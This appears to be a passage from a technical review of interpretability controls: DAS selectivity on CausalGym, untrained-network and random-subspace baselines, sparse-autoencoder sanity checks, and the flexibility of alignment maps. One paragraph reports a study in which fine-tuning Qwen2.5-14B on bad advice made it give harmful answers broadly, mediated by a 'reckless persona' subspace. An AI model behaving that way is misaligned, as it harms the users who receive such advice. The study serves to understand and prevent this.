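| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 31M | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
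| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 | 3.36 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 | 4.45 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 4.23 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 | 4.29 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 4.11 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 | 4.40 |
| 2.8B | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 4.38 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 4.67 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 4.20 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 4.36 |

On Pythia-1B, DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe (10.74 against 3.66) but lower selectivity (3.34 against 4.24). DAS is more selective than the probe at 14M and 31M, nearly equal at 70M, and less selective at every size from 160M upwards. Difference-in-means is also more selective than DAS from 1.4B upwards, while PCA and k-means are less selective than DAS at every size.

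The results behind these averages vary widely by task. On Pythia-1B, DAS has the larger effect on all 29 tasks, but the probe is more selective on 19. For example, the ranking clearly reverses on sentences such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", where the next word should be "ever" if the sentence starts with "No" and "never" if it starts with "The". There DAS has an effect of 14.09 but a selectivity of 2.02, while the probe has an effect of 7.14 and a selectivity of 7.12. DAS remains more selective on all four tasks about subordinate clauses. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the network's outputs during training.

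That conclusion is reasonable, but the last column shows why selectivity should not be treated as a localization score. From 160M upwards, the full-vector swap has the highest average selectivity. It fits no parameters, so it has little opportunity to score on arbitrary words, but it cannot identify which part of the activation carries the variable.

### How the published selectivity is calculated

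Subtracting a method's control effect from its real effect after averaging would not reproduce the published figures. Arora and colleagues subtract at each site first and only then take the best region:

selectivity = average over layers of max over regions of (real effect - control effect)

Suppose a layer has two regions. In the first, DAS has a real effect of 10 and a control effect of 8. In the second, the effects are 6 and 1. The published formula subtracts the control effect from the real effect within each region and takes the larger difference, which is 6 - 1 = 5. Subtracting the best control effect from the best real effect would instead give 10 - 8 = 2. A method's selectivity and its effect can therefore come from different regions.

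The formula never gives less than the simple difference, so the overall control effect for DAS on Pythia-1B must be at least 10.74 - 3.34 = 7.40. DAS therefore shifted the odds between " dog" and " give" far more than the probe shifted the odds between the real words.

A method's selectivity can exceed its effect. On Pythia-1B, the probe has an effect of 5.59 and a selectivity of 11.38 on the "cleft" task, which contrasts "What the young man did was" with "What the young man ate was". This is possible only if the control effect is negative, meaning that the swap favoured the wrong control word. Grammar probably explains this, because a verb like " give" is more natural after "did was" than a noun like " dog". If the control assigns " dog" to the "did" sentences, the network's knowledge of grammar works against the arbitrary labels. The full swap's selectivity (12.31) also exceeds its effect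 (6.04).

If Arora and colleagues had assigned the two words the other way round, the probe's control effect would have changed sign and its selectivity on this task would have been near zero. The overall ranking does not depend on this choice, since the Pythia-1B averages without "cleft" and its longer variant are 3.86 for the probe and 3.33 for DAS. Running the control with both assignments and averaging the results would be a simple improvement.

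*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses *CausalGym* tasks, but it defines selectivity as a total variation distance between probability distributions, so its selectivity figures are not comparable with these.

### What the control measures

Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, so their probe had to memorise words. Arora and colleagues note that they could not copy this design exactly, because in *CausalGym* the input words already determine the answer. Their control instead keeps two real classes and assigns each an arbitrary output word. DAS therefore does not have to memorise a list of words, and only has to map a distinction that the network may well represent to a new pair of outputs.

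Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive a formula that makes this easier to see. For small changes, the effect of a swap along a unit direction d is approximately

effect ≈ (w·d) × (d·Δ)

Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, so d·Δ measures how much the two sentences differ along d. w is the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation, so w·d measures how strongly moving along d changes the log odds. A full swap changes the log odds by w·Δ.

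The control changes the output words, so it changes w but not Δ. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The sentences then differ only along the first axis and the output depends only on the second, so a full swap has no effect. A swap along the direction halfway between the axes, (0.71, 0.71), has an effect of 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, because it turns a difference along the first axis into a movement along the second. Training on outputs can find such a direction, but only if the two classes differ consistently along Δ. A site that does carry the variable can therefore have a high control score. A high score shows that the intervention can write arbitrary outputs, but gives little evidence about memorisation.

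The same mathematics suggests that subtraction can be unfair to DAS, giving it lower selectivity even when it hasn't picked a worse site. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, for one pair, the largest effect of any single direction is approximately ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). Suppose a site carries the variable, the control words are as easy to influence as the real ones, and a full swap has no effect on the control words. The best direction then has an effect of ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) on the real task and ½|w||Δ| on the control, so its selectivity is ½ w·Δ. A direction along Δ, which difference-in-means would give in the ideal case, has an effect of w·Δ on the real task and 0 on the control, so its selectivity is twice as high at the same site. This is only an idealised case, because the formula is a small-change approximation and the effects in *CausalGym* are much too large for it.

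Subtraction can also remove too little. One task tests whether Pythia-160M can track "what" through four embedded clauses, as in "I know what the mother said the friend remarked ...". The model answers at chance, and a full swap has an effect of only 0.02, so its answer hardly depends on the variable. DAS still has an effect of 4.33 and a selectivity of 1.44, compared with 0.02 for the probe. Part of this selectivity may come from choosing the best region after the subtraction. One precaution is to train only on items that the model gets right, as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) does when it applies DAS with the same odds measure.

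### How firm the reversal is

Whether the ranking flips with model size depends on whether selectivity is measured as the difference between the real and control effects or as the ratio of that difference to the real effect. On Pythia-14M, DAS leads the probe in selectivity by 1.84 to 1.38 when measured as a difference, but this is only 47% of its own effect, while the probe's selectivity is 119% of its effect. By this ratio, DAS is behind the probe at every size, so the ranking never flips. The difference favours methods with large effects, since a method can lose most of a large effect to the control and still have more left than a weaker method's entire effect. The ratio can be misleading for methods that do almost nothing. On Pythia-1B, a random direction has an effect of 0.03 and a selectivity of 0.04, which would make it more selective than any serious method. Reporting the real and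 control effects side by side avoids having to choose between the two measures.

Tuning can also decide close comparisons. For every model above 70M, Arora and colleagues trained two probes with different strengths of regularisation and reported the better one, whereas DAS had a single setting. At 160M the two probes have selectivities of 3.27 and 2.75, on either side of the 2.93 for DAS, so the first flip depends on which probe is used. From 410M upwards both probes beat DAS, usually by a wide margin. In the 410M row, the effect and selectivity reported for probing come from different probes. DAS received some tuning on the three smallest models. Raising its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 increased its effect on Pythia-14M from 1.63 to 3.91. Both methods were tuned for a larger effect on the real task, and tuning for selectivity might have led to other settings.

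A bug in the released code is a more serious complication. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code passes the base and source token positions to the swap in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected it, the effects of the probes and difference-in-means rose almost to that of the full swap on those tasks. DAS, retrained in the same code, still had the largest effect on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they re-ran. DAS therefore does have a larger effect, but the published table exaggerates the gap. The published selectivities on these tasks warrant the same caution.

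### Other controls for learned interventions

The full swap can itself serve as a control. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that arbitrary labels cannot replace this comparison because they do not test whether the trained network itself produces an effect of the measured size at the site. On the median *CausalGym* task, the effect of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of the full swap, depending on the model. The same ratio for selectivity ranges from 0.52 to 1.70 and exceeds 1 only for the 14M and 31M models.

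Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested the role of the training objective. At the last activation before the output, a full swap changes the log odds by exactly as much as replacing the whole input would. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target word becomes more probable, had a larger effect than the full swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full-swap value, depending on the model. They then started from the same random directions and changed only the loss, using a squared error that is smallest when the DAS swap has the same effect as the full swap. The median effect was within 3.0% of the full-swap value.

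This is stronger evidence that the objective inflates DAS's effects than the " dog" and " give" control provides, because the task, the words and the starting directions all stay the same. However, it concerns only the size of the effects, and training a direction to have the right effect does not guarantee that it is the right direction.

Shuffled labels instead randomise the link between the input and the variable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses them in a study of multiple-choice items in which a cue points to one of the options. The control permutes the option labels independently for each training item, then repeats the procedure with the same items, site, number of dimensions, fitting method and intervention. Any effect that remains must come from the procedure, since the labels no longer identify the cue. The control does not match the real task exactly, because the shuffled data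 contain many more distinct pairs of options. As with probes, a weak effect after independent shuffling does not prove that the method has little freedom to fit.

To control for supervision in an intervention, researchers have to fit the method to shuffled labels and then intervene with the result. The control probes in *Refit the Probe*, for example, don't provide an estimate of how much a direction fitted to shuffled labels would change the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes shuffled labels among its controls for interventions on groups of features, and scores every condition by the same rule. However, its detailed comparison is with matched random features. These left the target word at a median rank of about 200 to 550, while the labelled features moved it into the top 70 in every domain.

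In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) reverse the arbitrary-output control by keeping the fitted subspace fixed and changing the words it has to produce. Their variable is the position of the correct answer among four options, and their model is Gemma-2-2B. They used DAS and a related method of their own to train 16-dimensional subspaces on questions with uppercase option labels, then relabelled the options with lowercase letters or digits. A subspace that merely pushed the output towards the training letters should fail on the new labels.

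With lowercase labels in both questions, every learned subspace moved the answer to the correct position on all 150 test pairs. When only the source had digits, the success rate was 92.4% to 95.8%. When the base had digits and the source kept its original labels, the rate fell to between 45.3% and 49.3%, although the model answers 95.0% of such questions correctly without intervention. Making no intervention gives a success rate of about 33%, because the correct position is already the same in one of the three equally weighted groups of pairs, and a random subspace does no better. The subspaces therefore captured more than a set of output letters, but the model does not rely on them alone when it answers with digits.

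## Untrained networks and random directions as baselines

In an untrained-network baseline, researchers apply the same method, with the same data, labels and settings, to a copy of the network with random weights. This differs from a control task, which keeps the trained network but makes the labels arbitrary. The untrained copy has learned nothing about grammar or arithmetic, so if the method scores as well on it as on the trained network, the score is no evidence that training put the variable where the method found it.

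The comparison is older than distributed alignment search (DAS). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information from randomised encoders with surprisingly high accuracy. It also cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a classifier's answer supposedly depends on. When they randomised the classifier's weights, some maps still looked plausible, so a plausible map did not show what the classifier had learned.

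### Which weights to randomise

Researchers can randomise a network in several ways, and each leaves something different in place.

| Version | What it keeps from the trained network | What a gap to the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original initialisation | The architecture | Training matters in some way |
| All weights redrawn | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | More matters than the scale of the weights |
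| Weights shuffled within each matrix | The architecture and the exact values of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Weights redrawn, embeddings kept | The vectors that represent the tokens | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block redrawn | Everything outside that block | That block matters |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used three of these versions on the Pythia language models: the original initialisation, and redrawn weights with and without the trained embeddings. On several measures, the redrawn networks resembled the trained one more closely than the original initialisation did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, while their redrawing preserves the trained size. Differences between a trained network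 and its original initialisation may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

Whether to keep the trained embeddings when randomizing the other weights depends on the claim being tested. Trained embeddings may already separate nouns from verbs. If a method scores well when the embeddings are kept but badly when all the weights are randomized, training produced the information, but the later layers may have added nothing to it.

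The control also has to suit the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations of the activations among its alternatives that take less compute than a full redraw. A rotation Q is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe because a·h = (Qa)·(Qh), so rotating the probe's weights along with the activations gives exactly the same score. The same rotation is a serious test for a method that selects individual neurons, because it mixes their activations.

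### What a random network preserves

An untrained network still carries much information about its input. Random embeddings give each word its own vector, which is the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn a tag for each vector. Random layers mix the vectors of different words, but residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry the original vector to later layers. This is why the MLP probe of Li and colleagues did far better than chance on part-of-speech tags even in a randomly initialised GPT-2.

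Heap and colleagues make a similar argument about sparse features. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z lists many features, few of them active at once, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The result has the same form with the same features, which now lie along the columns of WD. Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through a random two-layer network with a non-linearity, and the outputs were easier to describe with few active features than the inputs. Random networks may therefore strengthen sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

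If we compare a probe's accuracy only with random guessing, we attribute to the network everything the probe can decode, including information that was already in the words. Comparing it with a probe on an untrained network of the same architecture gives a better estimate of what training added.

### Formal null hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study of 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran a great many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has comparable false positives and should test its findings against an explicit null hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that a network with random weights would give the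 same result. The test has three steps:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Draw B random networks, run the whole method on each, including any fitting, and record the scores.
3. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a single test needs at least 20 to get below 0.05. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of the language model BERT-base and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests needs at least 239.

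The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the review's words. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from the untrained copies, although the later layers came closer. In the second, the probes predicted part-of-speech tags, and only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

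The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, yet by the final layers the difference had a Z-score of about 25, measured in standard deviations of the random networks' scores. These scores can vary so little that even a small improvement is highly significant, which is a reason to report the size of the gap along with the p-value.

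A non-significant result on the first task also needs careful interpretation. Single words such as "awful" already predict a review's tone, so training can add little that a linear probe on averaged activations could detect. The paper suggests a contrasting task whose answer is not linearly readable from the tokens.

Some researchers would prefer to fix such failures with better methods instead of more statistics. The paper responds that many existing fixes, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. It also concedes that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, which it considers the deeper problem and which null hypotheses don't solve. For example, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one algorithm doesn't rule out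 a high IIA for a rival.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

An untrained network is an easy baseline to interpret for probes because the labels depend only on the input. It is harder to interpret for interventions, which are scored on the network's output, because an untrained network doesn't produce sensible outputs. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Boundless DAS, the version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace, on the language model Alpaca.

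Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item's cost fell between two given prices and no otherwise. If the bounds are 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, the answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. They drew the amounts at random from 0.00 to 9.99 and kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on other intervals. With this restriction, it answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

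They considered four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly, so we cannot tell from Alpaca's answers alone which one it uses. The first checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, stores the result, and combines it with a check of the upper bound at the end. The second checks each bound and stores both results. The third computes the midpoint of the interval and compares the amount's distance from it with half the interval's width. The fourth stores the interval itself and checks the amount against it.

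The algorithms predict different effects for a swap. Suppose the base is the 3.50-dollar item above, and the source is an item that costs less than its own lower bound. Under the first algorithm, the swap changes the stored result to indicate that the base amount is too low, so Alpaca should switch from "Yes" to "No".

Wu and colleagues fitted a separate rotation at 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and at each token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They repeated every fit with three random seeds and kept the best. They also measured IIA with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

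| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the interval | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bracket identity | The interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.12 |

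The algorithms differ more when compared against random rotations than when compared by IIA alone (0.90 versus 0.70). Random rotations reach most of the 0.70 without any search, because fewer of the swaps for the last two algorithms should change the answer. The differences in the last column are somewhat too large for all four algorithms, since the highest IIA is the best of many sites and seeds.

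For the two boundary algorithms, IIA was high at layer 10 shortly after the amount, low at the next few tokens, and high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca checks the bounds soon after reading the amount and later copies the results to where it produces the answer. For the other two algorithms, IIA was moderately raised almost everywhere. In successful fits, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

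Replacing the learned rotation with a random one at the main site in layer 10 lowered IIA for the two-boundary algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of substantial structure in Alpaca. The drop shows that the search found something a random choice misses. But the random rotation was not trained, so the comparison does not show whether the search found a variable or forced the output. To test that, the random baseline needs the same opportunity to fit as the learned rotation had.

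### Boundless DAS on an untrained LLaMA

Wu and colleagues therefore fitted Boundless DAS to a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture as Alpaca. The untrained model got almost none of the prompts right. After fitting at the first layer, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always predicting the most common label would score 66%. At the sites near 66%, the swap moved probability towards "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish cases where the answer should be "yes" from cases where it should be "no". They could also push the untrained model towards "dog" and "give".

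Boundless DAS can make a random network produce chosen words. Its IIA of 69% is only slightly above the 66% baseline, but would look like partial success to anyone who compared it with 0%. Alpaca's IIAs of 0.90 and 0.86 are well above anything found in the untrained model, but its 0.70 and 0.72 for the unsupported algorithms are not.

The two models differed more clearly when Wu and colleagues kept the fitted rotations fixed and changed the prompts. The results for Alpaca were:

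| Test | Alpaca's accuracy on the task | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Interval used for fitting, 5.49 to 8.49 dollars | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New interval, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text added before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The first two rows are for the left-boundary algorithm and the others are for the two-boundary algorithm. GPT-4 wrote the 20 prefixes used as irrelevant text. With new answer words, IIA dropped in the top three layers at the last token, where the model had probably begun to turn the variable into a particular word. The same subspaces kept working at other locations.

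The untrained model's IIA fell to 0% on all of these checks. A score so far below the guessing rate suggests that the swaps no longer produced either of the two answers. The fit had relied on chance features of the original prompts, and Wu and colleagues warn that this may be more likely in very large models.

IIA was also 0% when they transferred the rotation to a second untrained LLaMA with a different random seed, but this is weaker evidence. Networks with different seeds have unrelated coordinates, so a rotation fitted to one would probably fail on the other even if it had located a real variable. The changed prompts are a fairer test because the network stays the same.

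The baseline has two other gaps. Wu and colleagues fitted rotations to the untrained model only at the first layer, whereas Alpaca's best early site was at layer 10. They also describe fitting rotations to only one untrained model, and by the formula above, a single random network cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

A low score on an untrained network only partly rules out the possibility that a localization method's results come from its own flexibility. DAS depends on the later layers to turn a swap into an answer, and random layers may be poor at this even if the method is very flexible. A trained network has mechanisms for producing words, which the method can exploit. In *CausalGym*, DAS shifted trained networks strongly between " dog" and " give", and a comparison with an untrained network would not have revealed this. The type of alignment map also matters. Wu and colleagues used rotations,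 while *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that sufficiently flexible maps can align algorithms with random networks too.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their features without labels, so they might seem less prone to this kind of false success. Their developers often evaluate them with automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the feature's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

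Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of each. They sampled 100 features per SAE and marked tokens in new passages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged from each feature's explanation whether the marks were in the right places, and they measured AUROC. On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. Reconstruction measures for the SAEs were also broadly similar.

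In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence, so a word no longer had a consistent vector. The AUROC fell nearly to chance, which shows that the score is not always high. The trained and randomised networks both have a stable link between words and activations, which this control lacks.

The features themselves were different. In the randomised networks, many were active on a single word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". Such a feature is easy to explain, which gives it a high score, but it merely repeats the input. Heap and colleagues quantified this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens:

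entropy = - sum over tokens of p × log p

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a token. A feature active on one word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it stayed lower. High entropy is no proof of an abstract feature, since the noise control had the highest values of all, but only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and good explanations.

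In earlier studies, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated interpretability separated trained from random one-layer transformers well, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept both findings, and their own data also showed a wider gap in smaller models. They argue that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas many meaningful words are. They claim only that the average score cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. An SAE on a random network arguably even describes that network accurately, since such a network passes on the identity of words.

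### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Another baseline keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three versions of this baseline. The first fixes the decoder at random directions and trains only the encoder. The second fixes the encoder at random weights and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, starts from random directions and lets each one move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

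On layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues report automated interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a concept, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. On *RAVEL*, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing others, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

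The last comparison depends on the soft-frozen decoder, in which training can still align features with useful directions to a considerable degree. Each feature's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the decoder or the encoder fully frozen, the *RAVEL* score was only about 0.57 to 0.63. For one type of SAE, the explained variance, which measures reconstruction, was 0.85 when fully trained, 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder, and about 0.6 with either part fully frozen.

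Even a score of 0.6 on *RAVEL* is high for random directions. The test trains a mask on labelled examples to choose which features to swap, and the SAE has 73,728 of them, 32 for every dimension of the activation. With that many directions to choose from, a supervised search can probably build a useful edit from almost any dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features, at least when features occur independently, which they do not in real networks.

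*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps to judge whether the small gaps on the real network exceed evaluation noise. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, and 0.004 for the overall *RAVEL* score. By this standard, noise is unlikely to explain the trained SAE's lead of 0.03 on interpretability or the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.01 on *RAVEL*, but it could explain the trained SAE's lead of 0.03 on sparse probing. The thresholds come from a different SAE on the same layer and don't account for variation between training runs, so they are only a guide.

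Chanin presents his audit as complementary to the random baselines, but it also suggests an interpretation of their results that is less critical of SAEs. On artificial data, sparse probing scores correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features, with rank correlations of 0.70 for one-feature probes and 0.76 for four-feature probes. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on features it could be expected to learn, although the SAEs' true quality varied widely. A near-tie between a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore mean that the benchmark is too easy or too noisy to separate them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment of SAEs.

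### Random subspaces of equal rank

Papers that remove or swap a learned subspace usually compare it with a random subspace of the same rank, meaning the same number of dimensions. The comparison is cheap, but the random subspace is often a weak opponent. If P projects onto a random subspace with k of d dimensions, then for any fixed vector v

average of |Pv|² = (k/d) × |v|²

A random subspace with 4 dimensions out of 5,120 contains less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length on average. A learned subspace can contain far more, because language models' activations vary much more along some directions than others. Removing such a subspace changes the network much more than removing a random one, so it may have a larger effect regardless of which variable the subspace carries.

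Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this problem with a result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on bad advice about one topic gives harmful answers on many. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a cautious speaker, and extracted a subspace from the differences in activation. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. The rate was 0.0% when Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and 27.5% when he instead removed a random subspace of equal rank.

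The two removals match in rank, layers and operation but differ in the share of the activation that the subspace carries, and Nadaf states that he did not run a control matched on that share. He also drew only one random subspace, so his confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between subspaces.

The answers became more coherent after the removal (96.3 against 85.9 out of 100), which is evidence against general damage to the model. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the one area where it was trained, so the removal may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment. Nadaf's reverse experiment controls better for the size of the change. Adding the learned direction to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

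A usage-matched control for removal would first measure the share of the activation that the learned subspace carries:

share = average of |Ph|² / average of |h|²

For a swap, the researcher should compute the share of squared length from the difference between the source and base activations instead of from h, because only that difference enters the network. The researcher then looks for random subspaces with the same share. If a learned subspace of 4 dimensions carried 5% of the squared length, a purely random subspace would need about 256 of 5,120 dimensions to match it, so the ranks would differ. To match both rank and share, the researcher can draw random directions from among those along which the activations are large. Either method needs several draws to show how much the effect varies.

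A random subspace is also a poor reference for claims about meaning. Nadaf extracted persona subspaces separately for four domains and found that they overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would. Subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped about 1,000 times as much as random ones. The comparison with random subspaces therefore shows that the persona subspaces share something across domains, but not that they share a persona. Comparing the persona and style subspaces with each other was more useful, and showed that only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay within the shared style subspace.

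*Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026), which tries to improve how a small language model solves maths problems, uses a stricter control. The control subspace has the same rank as the real one and comes from the same kind of calibration text, but with shuffled labels. It gave only limited gains over the unmodified model. The same procedure produces both subspaces, so the control is more likely than a random subspace to lie along directions the network uses. It also tests whether the correct labels made the difference.

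## How much freedom the fitted map has

Wu and colleagues fitted only rotations to their untrained LLaMA. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports near-perfect IIA on untrained language models when the alignment maps are more flexible. A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which maps the method could fit.

### From neurons to invertible networks

A swap applies the alignment map φ to the base and source activations, copies the coordinates that stand for the causal variable from the source to the base, and converts the result back:

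h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

The map must be invertible, since otherwise the last step would have no unique answer. The table lists the main classes of maps, from least to most flexible.

| Alignment map | What a swap can copy | Assumption about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whole neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Rotation | A linear subspace in any orientation | Variables lie in perpendicular subspaces |
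| Invertible linear map | A linear reading of the activation, possibly written back along a different direction | Variables lie in subspaces at any angle |
| Invertible neural network | A non-linear function of the activation | Variables may have curved or otherwise non-linear encodings |

A non-linear map can isolate variables that no subspace captures. Suppose a two-dimensional activation encodes one variable in its direction from the origin and another in its length. Converting to polar coordinates, which is a non-linear map, separates the two. If the base is (3, 4), with length 5, and the source has length 10, swapping the length gives (6, 8) and leaves the direction unchanged. Swapping the component along a fixed line cannot do this for every pair of base and source.

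The non-linear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* are reversible residual networks (RevNets). Each layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting in the reverse order recovers first x₂ = y₂ - G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ - F(x₂), so the map is invertible whatever F and G have learned. More layers, or wider F and G, make it more flexible.

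### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the network give that output, without a tie.
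4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The paper argues that these assumptions are mild. It proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because some tokens may never be the most likely output. Earlier work found that such tokens are rare in practice.

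A case with two inputs shows how the proof works. Sentence A has a singular subject and sentence B a plural one. Their activations differ, by the second assumption, so φ can give each its own label in every coordinate, say (1, 1) for A and (2, 2) for B. Copying the first coordinate from B to A gives (2, 1). This combination occurs only under an intervention, and it identifies both inputs, because the first coordinate is the source's label and the second is the base's. The algorithm predicts "are" for this swap. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output "are", so we can define φ⁻¹(2, 1) to be that activation.

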